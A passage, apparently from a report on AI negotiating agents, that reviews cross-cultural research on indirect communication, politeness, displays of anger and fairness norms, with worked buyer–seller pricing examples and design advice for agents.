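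In a larger study, *The Negotiation Dance*, Adair and Brett (2005) recorded 236 pairs in a 90-minute negotiation and examined the order of their moves. They classed the 102 pairs from Russia, Japan, Hong Kong and Thailand as high-context and the 89 from Germany, Israel, Sweden and the United States as low-context. The other 45 pairs joined an American with someone from Hong Kong or Japan. They coded each move together with the reply to it, across four stages: positioning the relationship, identifying the problem, generating solutions and reaching agreement. The frequency of particular sequences varied with culture. In the first two stages, answering information with information helped set up joint gains, as did sequences that paired an attempt at persuasion with information.

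Sorting pairs by country has the weaknesses already described, and grouping Russia with Thailand is odd. The most important finding for an agent is that mixed pairs took longer than the others to settle into a stable pattern, as Imai reports. A disjointed start is therefore weak evidence that no deal is possible, and the six-round limit in the buyer's mandate may be too short for talks with an unfamiliar counterpart.

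Imai gives a hypothetical example of a misunderstanding. An American negotiator asks a Japanese counterpart which issue matters most. The counterpart, meaning to cooperate, answers with an offer covering several issues. The American thinks the counterpart has dodged the question to be competitive, and responds competitively. The example shows why an agent should examine a package offer before deciding that its question went unanswered.

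### Three offers that reveal a priority

Suppose the seller has come down from $130 and makes three offers in a row. The buyer's agent rejects each one without asking any questions.

| Seller's offer | Price per unit | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| First | $110 | On time |
| Second | $101 | Two weeks late |
| Third | $108 | On time |

The prices alone look erratic, falling by $9 and then rising by $7. They make sense if the seller is conceding a little each time, so that no offer is better for the seller than the one before. Let s be the amount that a two-week delay saves the seller. Between the first and second offers, the seller gave up $9 in price and gained s. Since the second offer was no better for the seller, s is at most $9. Between the second and third, the seller gained $7 in price and gave up s, so s is at least $7.

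The buyer's agent has now narrowed the value of the two weeks to this seller to between $7 and $9 a unit. A delay costs the buyer only $3 a unit, so late delivery would add between $4 and $6 a unit to the joint gain (the true figure is $5).

The estimate of s is this precise only because the seller gave up just $1 a unit with each new offer. Had it given up $6 each time, the offers would have been $110 on time, $96 late and $98 on time, and the buyer's agent could have concluded only that s was between $2 and $14. It could not have been sure that the delay was worth more to the seller than the $3 it would cost the buyer. The method also fails if the seller's costs change during the talks, or if the seller sometimes takes back a concession.

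When the counterpart is software, its concessions may partly reflect the model's default behavior. For example, a model may lower its price by a few dollars every round regardless of its principal's costs. The rate at which it trades one issue for another is therefore more informative than how fast its price falls, though an unreliable model may get that rate wrong too.

The agent can check its inference by making two offers at once that are worth the same to the buyer. For example, the buyer might gain $15 from either paying $85 for on-time delivery or paying $82 for delivery two weeks late, while the seller would gain $15 from the first and $20 from the second. A seller who rejects both but calls the second one closer has confirmed that the extra time is a priority. The seller can also show this indirectly, by making a counteroffer near the second offer. Making both offers reveals something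 about the buyer's own trade-off between price and delivery time, so the agent should choose prices that leave room to bargain.

### When to stay after a high opening

The same kind of reasoning applies to the first message. A seller who opens at $130 may be a haggler who would settle at $85, or may mean $130. Let p be the probability that the seller is a haggler. If the buyer expects half the $30 joint gain from a haggler and nothing from anyone else, and another round costs $1 a unit, then staying pays when:

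p × $15 > $1

This holds when p exceeds 1 in 15, or about 6.7%. The assumed cost of $1 a unit is high, since it comes to $500 a round on an order of 500 units, and a software agent's message costs far less. If a round cost $5 for the whole order, p would only need to exceed 1 in 1,500.

Haggling can take several rounds, which raises the threshold for p, the probability that the seller haggles. The size of the increase depends on how soon the buyer can tell. Suppose a haggler needs six rounds to reach $85. If the buyer can always tell from the first reply, the buyer risks $1 to gain $9, and p must exceed 10%. If both kinds of seller behave alike until the sixth round, the buyer risks $6 to gain $9, and p must exceed 40%. An early counteroffer is valuable mainly because the reply helps the buyer tell the two kinds of seller apart.

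The agent can also work out how to use that reply. Say it begins with p at 20%, and that hagglers repeat their first price after one counteroffer 30% of the time, while other sellers do so 90% of the time. These figures are invented, but a principal with records of past negotiations could estimate real ones. If the seller repeats $130, p falls to 7.7%, which is still just above 1 in 15, so one more counteroffer is worth sending. If the seller repeats it again, p falls to 2.7% and the agent should leave.

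The buyer's agent in the original example did none of this. Its assumption that opening prices are nearly final could have been reasonable for most sellers. But even if only one seller in ten would have haggled down to $85, continuing to negotiate had an expected gain of $1.50 a unit, for a cost of $1. The agent lost the deal because it treated its best guess about the seller as a certainty.

A counteroffer is safest when the quoted price is above the buyer's limit, because the buyer would otherwise get nothing. If the limit is $100 and the seller quotes $95, accepting leaves the buyer $5 better off, and a counteroffer puts that gain at risk. Suppose hagglers would come down to $85, 20% of all sellers would take offence and leave, and the rest would hold at $95. A counteroffer is then better on average only if p, the probability that the seller is a haggler, exceeds 10%. An agent that has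 learned to haggle with everyone will sometimes lose good deals with people who quote honest prices.

### What models make of hints and soft refusals

Words, unlike numbers, may mean different things to the two sides. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) give the example of someone who asks whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. An American employee who could not finish it might say no. A Japanese colleague might signal the same doubt by replying, in Japanese, "It is possible," which sounds like agreement when translated literally into English. A buyer's agent that asks a supplier about delivery on the 15th could receive the same answer, record the date as settled and accept the price on that basis.

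Tenzer and colleagues tested whether a model adapts when it translates in the other direction. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translate five workplace emails by American employees into Japanese. One prompt was only a request for a translation, another identified the recipient as a Japanese colleague, and a third described the conventions of Japanese business communication. The researchers coded the translations for politeness, directness and softening, and 50 native speakers of Japanese rated the tone and said how likely they would be to comply. Prompts tailored to the culture could improve the translations' cultural fit.

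This is encouraging for principals who need an agent to write messages, and newer models may well need less help, but it is little evidence that agents can read indirect messages. A model that can soften a refusal when told to may still miss one addressed to it, especially if nobody has warned it to look. Tenzer and colleagues also distinguish between the values a model expresses and how it uses language. A model could endorse steep hierarchies in a questionnaire and still write a blunt email. They cite work by Kharchenko and coauthors in which models recognised that countries differ in their values but seldom adjusted their answers accordingly. Similarly, a bargaining agent might correctly explain, when asked, that "It is possible" can be a polite no, but still record it as a yes when a counterpart says it.

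Even a good reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether a reply is a refusal. Another supplier might write "It is possible" after checking the schedule, and mean it. The agent has to consider whether the supplier named a date, whether earlier answers were firmer, and whether the next offer still assumes late delivery. When these clues are missing, the agent should compare the cost of each mistake. If the buyer relies on a delivery that comes two weeks late, it loses $3 a unit, or $1,500 on 500 units. Even if only one such reply in 100 is a refusal, the expected loss is $15, more than a confirming message costs. The agent should therefore treat the date as open until the supplier has put it in an offer.

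Two agents can also create vagueness that neither principal wanted, even when both principals are direct people. For example, a seller tells its agent plainly that it cannot deliver on the 15th. The agent is writing in a language in which its model has learned to soften refusals, so it tells the buyer's agent that the date "may be somewhat difficult." The buyer's agent takes this as an invitation to offer more money.

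### Telling a misunderstanding from a real gap

Clearing up a misunderstanding can save a negotiation only if the misunderstanding is what prevents a deal. If the seller needs at least $110 and the buyer can pay no more than $100, clearer messages will only help them find out sooner that they can't agree. Some signs help distinguish the two situations.

| What happens | Likely explanation | What the agent can do |
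|---|---|---|
| The counterpart asks again about a point already answered | Misunderstanding | Restate the whole offer with figures and dates |
| The counterpart's words and offers disagree | Misunderstanding, or a soft refusal | Ask for the disputed term in a written offer |
| A package offer follows a question about priorities | An indirect answer | Work out the trade that the package implies |
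| The counterpart keeps refusing but also keeps replying | Some room may remain | Change a different issue |
| Both sides have restated their terms, and no issue has moved for several rounds | No zone of possible agreement | Leave, and say which change would reopen the talks |

Adair, Okumura and Brett's transcripts, in which Americans kept asking their Japanese counterparts such questions, partly support the first row. The other rows are reasonable inferences that a principal should check against its own records. None of the rows is conclusive, since someone may repeat a question to gain time, and a seller who has stopped making concessions may only be waiting for a better offer.

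### Methods of repair

The simplest repair is to restate an offer in explicit terms. After a reply of "It is possible", the buyer's agent might write: "We would order 500 units at $85 for delivery on the 15th. If the 29th is easier for you, we could also consider that date at $82." This states every figure without committing the buyer to anything new, and the supplier can correct the date by choosing the second option instead of saying no. Asking "So is that a yes or a no?" is just as explicit, but it makes the supplier refuse directly if the date doesn't work.

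Agents can prevent some misunderstandings by agreeing on conventions before they exchange prices. One of them might propose that opening prices are starting points, that each message will state every term, and that a refusal will include a counteroffer where possible. The buyer's agent would not have left if it had known that $130 was a starting point. But a seller who used to quote honest prices may add a margin on learning that the buyer intends to haggle, and a seller with plenty of room to lower its price may declare that its first price is final because it loses nothing by saying so. Statements about conventions help an agent interpret later messages, but it should still compare them with the offers.

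Sending a structured offer alongside the free text removes another source of error. The message can be as warm or roundabout as the sender likes, because separate fields list the price, quantity and delivery date and show whether the sender is offering, accepting or refusing. If the text and the fields conflict, the agent asks before going further. But Eom and Khandwekar's agents had such fields, and nearly half their English negotiations still failed. The buyer's agent can read the seller's exact price from the fields, but not whether the seller would take less.

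When the remaining doubt is about custom, the principal may know the answer. A purchasing manager who has bought from a supplier for twenty years can probably say what "somewhat difficult" means when that supplier writes it. The agent should send a question that the principal can answer at a glance, with the original wording, the agent's own reading and the likely consequences of each possible reading. It should also combine similar cases. If 200 of 1,000 suppliers open far above the buyer's limit, one question to the manager about how sellers in that trade set their opening prices could save most of those negotiations.

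Hua, Qu and Haffari (2024), in *Assistive Large Language Model Agents for Socially-Aware Negotiation Dialogues*, had two language models negotiate over a product, a house or a salary while a third repaired messages that violated social norms by rewriting them. They chose examples for the third model's prompt by their effect on the negotiation's outcome, and found the method effective on all three topics. Tenzer and colleagues later used a simpler method, putting guidance on norms into the prompt of the model that writes the message.

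A helper can remove an insult before anyone reads it, but it can also introduce a misunderstanding. If it changes "We cannot pay more than $97 with late delivery" to "A higher price would be challenging for us", the message is more polite but no longer states the limit. Developers should let the helper change the wording but not the structured offer. The helper also works only on messages that someone has written. It could not have helped the buyer's agent that left after the first price, because a polite farewell violates no norm.

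### Whether one adaptable side is enough

Most of these methods assume that a principal can improve matters by making its own agent more flexible. The evidence from research on people is mixed. In *The culturally intelligent negotiator*, Imai and Gelfand (2010) studied cultural intelligence, the ability to adapt to culturally diverse situations. They measured it with a 20-item self-rating questionnaire covering awareness, knowledge, motivation and behaviour. At least a week later, they paired American students with students from China, Japan or Korea who had lived in the United States for less than five years.

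Each pair had 20 minutes to negotiate how a wine shop and a grocery would share a building. Of the five issues, two allowed a profitable trade, two were purely distributive, and on one both shops wanted the same thing. Of the 75 pairs, 62 reached agreement and allowed the researchers to record them. Imai and Gelfand counted how often one person offered useful information and the other responded with a different kind, such as answering a package offer with a statement of priorities. Such exchanges were rare, at about 2 in every 100, but pairs that had more of them earned more jointly.

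Pairs with higher cultural intelligence had more of these exchanges of information. The lower of the two partners' scores predicted them better (standardised effect 0.30, barely statistically significant) than the higher score did (0.13, not significant). Imai and Gelfand conclude that the less culturally intelligent partner determines how much information a pair exchanges, because an exchange needs two people. If the same is true of AI agents, a principal may not be able to solve the problem by buying a better agent, since the other side's agent could still limit the exchange.

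The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it appears. In a sample of this size, each estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.15, so the difference between 0.30 and 0.13 could easily be due to chance. Cultural intelligence predicted the exchanges, and the exchanges predicted joint profit, but a pair's average cultural intelligence score had almost no direct correlation with its profit (−0.04). *Cultural intelligence predicts intercultural negotiation effectiveness*, a follow-up experiment at Victoria University of Wellington, varied the composition of the groups and did find that cultural intelligence predicted how well they negotiated. It attributed the effect to the overall score, whereas Imai and Gelfand had attributed theirs mainly to motivation.

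In the 2001 study, the Japanese managers adapted to the American style and understood the Americans' priorities, but the mixed pairs still achieved lower joint gains than same-culture pairs. Together with Imai and Gelfand's results, this makes it fairly likely that one adaptable side is often not enough to find trades across several issues.

A counteroffer from the buyer's agent can be enough to fix a simpler problem, such as the impasse at $130, after which the seller would have haggled as usual. An agent can also reduce what it needs from the other side. To find the delivery trade, for example, the buyer's agent could offer two packages of equal value to the buyer and ask which one the seller prefers. The seller would then not have to describe its costs, as it would in an open discussion. None of these studies tested this approach with counterparts from several cultures, so its advantage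 is plausible but unproven.

Misunderstandings can continue when both sides adapt. If the buyer's agent becomes indirect to suit the seller while the seller's agent becomes direct to suit the buyer, each will again face a style it did not expect. It is safer for an agent to keep its own offers clear throughout and adapt how it interprets the replies.

### Explicitness is also a custom

Someone used to indirect bargaining could object that all this advice favours the other party's habits. Low-context negotiators would ask for restated terms, declared conventions and labelled fields anyway. In Adair, Okumura and Brett's 2001 study, the Japanese managers adapted, and a system that requires plain statements from everybody would make that one-sided adaptation permanent. It could also remove useful ambiguity. A seller who leaves it unclear whether $90 is final can lower the price later without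 embarrassment. If the system makes the seller tick "final" or "not final", the seller must either bluff outright or reveal a willingness to accept less.

The objection is right about requirements placed on the counterpart, but it is much weaker against an agent that is explicit about its own offers, since the counterpart can still answer however it prefers. Package offers also belong to the indirect tradition at least as much as to the direct one, because their terms are precise but the priorities behind them are left unstated.

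The same principle can guide the design of the structured fields. Price, quantity and date have to be exact before anyone ships the goods, whatever the principals' customs. The seller doesn't have to say whether a price is final, so that field should accept "not stated", and the buyer's agent should not count that answer against the seller. If a seller dislikes the form, the buyer's agent could fill in the fields from the seller's ordinary messages, since the buyer is the one who wants a clear record. The seller would still need to see and confirm the fields before the order goes through.

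## Choosing a tone: politeness, face and anger

Structured fields specify an offer's terms, but the agent still has to write the message around them. Suppose the seller now asks $110 a unit for on-time delivery, and the buyer's agent decides to counter with $78. If the seller finds the wording insulting, they may leave, even though the same figure worded differently would have kept the talks going.

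### How a refusal threatens face

The best-known account of polite wording is *Politeness*, in which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson (1987) tried to explain why speakers of different languages soften what they say in such similar ways. Their answer was face, which they divided into positive face, the want to be approved of, and negative face, the want to be left unimpeded (Dimitrova-Galaczi, *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*). Rejecting $110 threatens the seller's positive face by suggesting that they asked too much, and countering with $78 threatens their negative face by pressing them to give something up.

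Brown and Levinson treated the weight of a threat as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the speaker and the hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition this kind of act is in a given culture. As W rises, the speaker moves from a plain statement to friendly reassurance, then to respectful hedging, then to a hint, and finally to saying nothing.

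With invented scores from 1 to 5, a buyer who refuses the price of a new supplier, one of many in the market, might face D = 5, P = 1 and R = 2, so W is 8. A buyer who refuses the price of its only source, a firm it has known for twenty years, might face D = 1, P = 5 and R = 2, so W is again 8. By the formula, both refusals need equal care, though most people would write quite differently to a stranger and to an old acquaintance they depend on. If people in the supplier's trade regard haggling over a quotation as an accusation of dishonesty, R might be 5 and W would rise to 11. The formula is more useful as a list of things to check than as a calculation, because it includes no way to measure its terms.

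### One rejection in three tones

Here are three ways to reject $110 and propose $78.

| Tone | Message | What it might wrongly signal |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "No. $110 is too high. We offer $78." | That $78 is final, or that the buyer thinks the seller is cheating |
| Courteous | "Thank you for the revised price. $110 is more than we can pay for this order. We offer $78." | That the buyer is short of money, or that thanks mean approval of the price |
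| Deferential | "We value your work and are sorry to raise this. $110 may be a little difficult for us. Might something nearer $78 be possible?" | That $110 is almost acceptable |

The deferential message could easily cause an impasse. If the seller takes "a little difficult" as a request for 5% off, the next price will be $104.50, still above the buyer's limit of $100, and the seller may believe it has done what the buyer asked. The message also changes the offer, because "something nearer $78" could mean $90. A seller who proposes $90 and then meets resistance has some reason to feel misled.

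The courteous message avoids this because it shows politeness by thanking the other side and giving a reason, and states the number without a hedge. An agent may not write this way by default. The model that softened refusals about three times as often in Korean as in English had not been told to be more polite in Korean.

### Whose face, and by whose rules

Brown and Levinson mostly explain how someone words a single act. Face negotiation theory, which the communication scholar Stella Ting-Toomey began developing in 1985, covers a whole conflict and considers whether each person is trying to protect their own face, the other person's, or both. The theory predicts that people in individualistic cultures will attend more to their own face and more often confront or dominate, while people in collectivistic cultures will attend more to the other person's and more often avoid the conflict or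 give way.

It also distinguishes preventing a loss of face from repairing one. Prevention is more practical for a bargaining agent. A seller who has defended $110 for three rounds may find it embarrassing to drop to $85 without a reason. If the buyer's agent offers to take delivery two weeks later, the seller can attribute the lower price to the new date. The seller then keeps face and also saves money from the later delivery.

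The theory's predictions are based largely on national differences in individualism, and national averages are a weak guide to how one person will behave. Later versions added a measure of how independent of others each person feels. That is closer to what an agent would need, but it is hard to observe in a few messages.

According to Lim's *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s*, the claim to universality is the part of Brown and Levinson's theory that has drawn the most dissent. Some critics describe a different system, which they call discernment. In Brown and Levinson's account, a speaker chooses polite words to offset a particular threat, whereas under discernment the speaker uses the forms that the social setting requires, whether or not there is a threat. Dimitrova-Galaczi reports that scholars have proposed discernment as the basis of politeness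 in non-Western cultures. Japanese honorifics are the usual example, since a speaker may need them even to mention the weather to a superior.

Brown and Levinson can reply that their formula already includes culture, through R (how much a culture considers an act to be an imposition) and through the way people judge distance and power. This defends the formula, but the theory predicts much less if R can take whatever value fits a culture's behaviour.

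For the buyer's agent, the dispute affects how to interpret a polite refusal. Deferential wording that the seller chose for this occasion may indicate reluctance or a willingness to negotiate. If the seller writes to every customer that way, the wording reveals nothing about the price, and only a sudden change in formality would be informative. The seller's earlier messages are the best evidence of whether the wording is habitual.

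### A wedding caterer in two moods

Experiments on displayed emotion test whether tone changes what people agree to when the terms stay the same. In *Cultural Variation in Response to Strategic Display of Emotions During Negotiations* (2007 working paper, published as a journal article in 2008), Kopelman and Rosette asked participants to imagine that they were about to marry and that their caterer had estimated $14,000. In a video, the caterer's business manager, played by an American actress, asked for $16,995 and said that another couple wanted the date. She smiled and nodded in one version and was antagonistic and insistent in the other. Participants could only accept or refuse.

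Among 28 Asian MBA students, 35.5% of those who saw the friendly manager accepted the offer, compared with none of those who saw the hostile one. The second experiment compared executives from Hong Kong and Israel. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and test statistics that Kopelman and Rosette report.

| Participants | Accepted from friendly manager | Accepted from hostile manager |
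|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 71% (20 of 28) | 14% (2 of 14) |
| Israel | 57% (8 of 14) | 50% (10 of 20) |

Kopelman and Rosette had predicted the contrast. They expected the Hong Kong executives to associate respect with humility and deference, and a values questionnaire showed a difference in that direction. For Israel, they pointed to *dugri*, a style of straight talk in which bluntness can show sincerity.

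The Hong Kong gap is large enough to be credible despite the small sample. The Israeli result is less clear, because a gap of 7 points between groups of 14 and 20 has a standard error of about 17 points. The data are therefore compatible with either a strong preference for the friendly manager or none. The difference between the two gaps, 50 points, is about 2.3 times its standard error, so the two groups are unlikely to have reacted alike. The experiment had no neutral video, so it cannot separate the benefit of warmth from the harm of hostility.

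The friendly manager did at least as well in both groups, so an agent can use this result without guessing where its counterpart comes from.

### When anger won concessions and when it lost them

Earlier research, mostly with Western participants, had found that people concede more to an angry negotiator because they infer that the negotiator is tough and close to a limit. Hajo Adam, Aiwa Shirako and William Maddux (2010) tested whether this holds for East Asian negotiators in three experiments with students at one university in the western United States.

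The first was a written scenario in which the 130 participants imagined selling technical equipment to a client who insisted on a warranty, and said how likely they were to include it. Everyone read the same dialogue, except that the client sounded angry in half the cases. The client's anger made European Americans more willing to include the warranty and Asian and Asian American participants less willing.

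In the second experiment, 155 students sold mobile phones over a computer, bargaining over price, warranty and the length of a service contract for up to six rounds. They believed the buyer was another student, but a program made a fixed series of offers. In the angry condition, the program also sent messages saying that the student's offers were making the buyer furious. European Americans again gave up more when the buyer was angry, and the Asian and Asian American group gave up less. After adjusting for opening offers, anger accounted for 8% of the variation in concessions among European Americans and 7% in the Asian and Asian American group.

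The third experiment is the most useful for designing an agent, because it varied the norm separately from the participants' cultural backgrounds. All 182 students faced the angry buyer. Some first read that most people express anger in negotiations and that doing so was acceptable in this study. Others read the opposite, and a third group read neither statement. With no information about the norm, European Americans conceded more than the Asian and Asian American group. The difference disappeared among students who had read the same statement, whichever one it was. Asian and Asian American students conceded more when told that anger was acceptable, and European Americans conceded less when told that it was unacceptable.

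A few sentences of instruction were therefore enough to remove a cultural difference. The difference depended on whether people thought anger was allowed in that setting. The habits of users on an online marketplace could have the same effect, and two people from one city could disagree about what is allowed in a purchasing negotiation.

The samples and study design limit how far the result generalizes. The Asian and Asian American group combined people from up to ten countries, including the United States, who were all studying in America. None of them negotiated face to face, and nobody knew the angry buyer's background.

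### Replications and complications

The general effect of anger has replicated better than some findings about when it works. The angry messages in the phone experiment came from 2004 work by Gerben van Kleef and colleagues. FORRT's *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that an independent team repeated that work in 2017 and found almost the same pattern. For a 2008 study of when anger helps and when it backfires, FORRT's *A social functional approach to emotions in bargaining* lists three replications, of which two failed and one gave mixed results.

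Later work suggests that nationality alone does not predict the cultural reversal that Adam, Shirako and Maddux found, which neither entry concerns. *When anger and happiness generate concessions* (Ramirez-Marin, Diaz and Guzman, 2022) reports three studies in a single country, in which angry opponents from another national culture obtained larger concessions. *Does it pay to be angry in intercultural negotiations* (Bertram and Sharma, 2024) reports how 429 American professionals responded to an angry Chinese counterpart. Those with an "action-oriented" personality (roughly, a readiness to turn intentions into action) conceded more when they had high power than when they had low power. The others conceded about the same amount regardless of their power or the counterpart's anger.

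The effect of anger also depends on the angry person's background. According to Rice Business's summary of *Not all anger is created equal* (Adam and Shirako, 2013), angry East Asian negotiators won more cooperation than angry European Americans and seemed tougher and more threatening. In the final experiment, with 110 participants, this happened only among people who held the stereotype that East Asians are unexpressive. These people apparently read more into anger when they did not expect it.

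A meta-analysis of 64 studies found that negative emotion generally increases the other side's concessions but reduces their trust. Rice Business' *Mad Skills*, on research by Adam and Jeanne Brett, reports that some anger won more than none but too much was a problem, and that displays of anger can harm long-term relationships.

On this evidence, a negotiating agent should not display anger by default. If its counterparts were an even mix of the two groups in the phone experiment, the extra concessions from one group would roughly cancel the losses from the other, but the loss of trust would remain. Few principals know that every counterpart accepts anger, though one who did might gain from it in a single sale.

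### Anger in a dispute

All these experiments concern deals not yet made. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) studied a sale that had gone wrong, with 4,061 people from more than 75 countries acting out the dispute by text chat. The buyer had paid $75 for a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a terminally ill nephew and received one with another player's name. The seller believed the website had promised only a Los Angeles Lakers jersey, with all sales final. Each side read its own version of events and learned that the other had posted an insulting review.

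The two could settle four matters: a refund, the buyer's review, the seller's review and an apology. Most bargaining experiments tell participants how much each issue is worth to them. Hale and colleagues let participants divide 100 points among the issues themselves, so that differences in what people wanted could show. A participant's score was:

U = sum over the issues of (points given to the issue × share of it obtained)

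A buyer who gave 70 points to the refund and 30 to an apology, and who got the apology and half the refund, would score 30 + 35 = 65. Participants received their score as a percentage of a $3 bonus, in this case $1.95. Hale and colleagues also measured how much room each pair had for a profitable trade, as one minus the cosine similarity of their two sets of points. The measure is 0 when both people weight the issues identically and 1 when they care about entirely different ones.

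About 18% of the disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5% in a similar set of chats in which people bargained over camping supplies. Hale and colleagues attribute the difference to anger and entrenched positions. The payment rules may explain part of it, because walking away paid a fixed $0.70, so anyone who expected to score 23 points or fewer did better by leaving.

The researchers had GPT-4o score each message for anger, compassion and four other emotions. Buyers generally began angrier than sellers. In disputes that ended without agreement, sellers responded with anger and buyers then became angrier still. In those that ended in agreement, sellers did not return the anger and the buyers' anger subsided. An anger spiral would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not assign sellers to be calm or angry. Some buyers may have been impossible to satisfy, which would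 have provoked the seller and prevented a settlement however the seller replied.

In a sample of 406 conversations, the emotion scores also accounted for almost half of the variation in how participants felt afterwards about the process and their partner. Hale and colleagues then fitted a model to pairs of Americans and applied it to other pairs. Averaged over four kinds of feeling, the model explained 24% of the variation among other American pairs, 21% among Canadians, 19% among Britons, 14% among Mexicans and 5% among South Africans.

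Either the same emotional words went with different feelings in different countries, or GPT-4o misjudged the emotion in some countries' messages. Hale and colleagues could not separate these explanations and suspect that both apply. An agent that uses a general-purpose model to monitor a counterpart's mood faces the same uncertainty, and may be least accurate with people whose habits it has the least information about.

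KODIS covers many countries, but unevenly. Half of the 1,656 human pairs consisted of two Americans, and only 341 pairs were mixed. When Hale and colleagues grouped countries by their scores for dignity, face and honor, no East Asian country had the ten participants needed for inclusion. Researchers therefore cannot use KODIS to test whether anger backfires more with East Asian negotiators.

The study also provides little evidence so far about software as a counterpart. GPT-4 took the missing role when nobody was free within seven minutes, which happened for 749 participants, but the analysis excludes these conversations. A later comparison would have to account for GPT-4 always writing first, whereas the buyer wrote first in human pairs, and for the study's instructions, which implied a human partner.

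### Why the same anger has opposite effects

An angry message can make its reader revise an estimate of the sender's limit or want to retaliate. In deal-making, the revised estimate often matters more. Suppose a buyer values a product at $100 a unit, and the buyer's agent thinks the seller's lowest price is about $75 and plans to offer $80. If an angry refusal convinces the agent that the lowest price is nearer $85, it may offer $88 and still expect to gain $12 a unit. It raises its offer because the anger seemed to reveal the seller's limit, and because losing the deal would cost the buyer more than the extra $8.

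Now suppose the parties made their deal and 500 units arrived two weeks late. The buyer has lost $1,500 and blames the seller, who blames the buyer's change to the order. An angry message is now mainly an accusation. Paying may look like admitting fault, and neither side can escape the loss by finding another partner, so the seller has more reason to defend itself or threaten something in return. As the phone experiment showed, people can have both reactions in either setting, and what they consider legitimate affects which one prevails.

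Anger from a software agent should be less informative than anger from a person. A model can easily produce a furious sentence whatever its principal's limit is, so a counterpart who knows this has little reason to revise their estimate of that limit. The counterpart may still resent the insult. The buyer's mandate forbids false statements, so it also rules out pretending to have reached a limit.

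When the counterpart is angry, the agent should check whether the complaint is about a price still under discussion or something that has already happened. If it is about price, the agent should keep its planned offer unless the counterpart also presents new facts. If it is about a past problem, such as late goods, the agent should acknowledge the complaint, propose a remedy, and probably bring in the principal early.

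### Terms first, wording second

These findings suggest that an agent should fix the terms before it words the message, and that the wording should not change them. In the running example, ordinary software and the mandate would fix the price at $78, the quantity at 500 units and delivery on time. The model would then write the message in whatever tone suits the seller, and a separate check would confirm that the text states the same offer as the structured fields. The deferential message above would fail that check because it says "nearer $78" instead of $78.

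The rule guards against ambiguous instructions. A principal who asks for a "cooperative" agent may want only good manners but get an agent that also concedes readily, as Eom and Khandwekar's cooperative buyers did. The Project Deal result on aggressive instructions gives some reason to think that an agent can keep tone separate from price. Neither experiment tested the rule, which is still based only on reasoning about agent design.

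A principal can easily test whether a seller's tone changes a buying agent's offers. The principal sends the agent the same offer of $110 per unit in a gracious message and in a rude one, then compares the agent's structured replies over many runs. If the agent offers $2 more per unit on average after the rude message, any seller who discovers this could gain $1,000 on an order of 500 units by being rude. The principal can then repeat the comparison with the agent's own tone set to blunt and to courteous.

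Some designers deliberately tie an agent's terms to emotion. Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, built a humanoid robot that adjusts its demands in response to a person's facial expressions. The robot holds its position when it reads a change in expression as positive, and concedes when it reads the change as negative, to avoid an impasse. Expressions have more influence when the person has been responding to the robot's moves, and less as the deadline approaches.

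In a study with 66 participants, a negotiating robot that learned each person's expressions earned more for itself than a version with a fixed model of faces, and people conceded more to it. The participants' own results did not change significantly. Both versions let the emotions they read affect their demands, so the study shows the value of reading faces accurately but does not test whether a robot that ignored faces would have done worse. A person who worked out how the robot responded could also frown on purpose to influence its demands.

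### When tone is one of the terms

Separating terms from wording fails when the other side wants a particular tone for its own sake. An apology was one of the four issues in KODIS. To the buyer who gave it 30 points, it was worth $0.90 of the $3 bonus, and it might have cost the seller nothing. An agent that left apologies to the wording stage could give one away while still arguing over the refund, or withhold one that would have settled the dispute. In such cases the apology belongs among the terms, along with its wording, its recipient and whether it will be published. The mandate should also specify whether the agent may apologise at all, since some principals will worry about admitting fault.

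An offer can also be polite or rude, however it is worded. If the seller comes down from $110 to $104 and the buyer's agent repeats $78, warm phrasing may not hide that the agent has given nothing in return. Where people expect every concession to bring another, even a move to $79 may matter more than a paragraph of thanks. The family firm's customary last reduction for an old customer is a gesture of this kind. A buyer's agent with $1 a unit reserved for such gestures could settle at $84 and add the last dollar as a courtesy, without having to decide during the talks how much to spend on politeness.

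## Dividing the gains when ideas of fairness differ

Conceding a final dollar as a courtesy only helps if both sides already think an even split, at a price near $85, is reasonable. But the seller's principal may believe that a small supplier deserves more than half when dealing with a large customer, while the buyer's principal may believe that a customer who could easily buy elsewhere should keep the larger part. Two agents that faithfully argue for these views can lose the whole $30 gain in a dispute over a few dollars.

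### What people offer and what they refuse

Economists study such judgments mainly with the ultimatum game, the same take-it-or-leave-it division that language models played in English and three Indian languages. If responders cared only about money, they would accept any positive amount, and proposers who foresaw this would offer as little as possible. But Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16% of offers.

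An offer is hard to interpret, because someone who offers 40% may want to be fair or may only fear a refusal. A rejection is clearer evidence of a fairness norm, since the responder gives up the offered share to enforce it.

In the best-known comparison between countries, *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (1991), Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues ran a bargaining game and a market with many traders in all four cities. The markets reached the same outcome in every city, so differences of language, currency or experimenter probably did not cause the differences in bargaining. Average offers were between 40% and 50% in every city, highest in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, lower in Tokyo and lowest in Jerusalem. Costa-Gomes and Zauner reanalyzed these data in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States* and found that,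 on average, responders in all four countries put a negative value on the proposer's earnings.

Offers varied more when the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues took the game to 15 small-scale societies. Their 2001 paper reported average offers from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to over 50% among the Lamalera of Indonesia. The Machiguenga figure comes from only 21 people. A longer report in 2005 linked higher offers to more market trade and greater gains from cooperating in daily life. Refusals also varied, and in a 2010 study of 15 populations, people in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair offers, according to the Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026).

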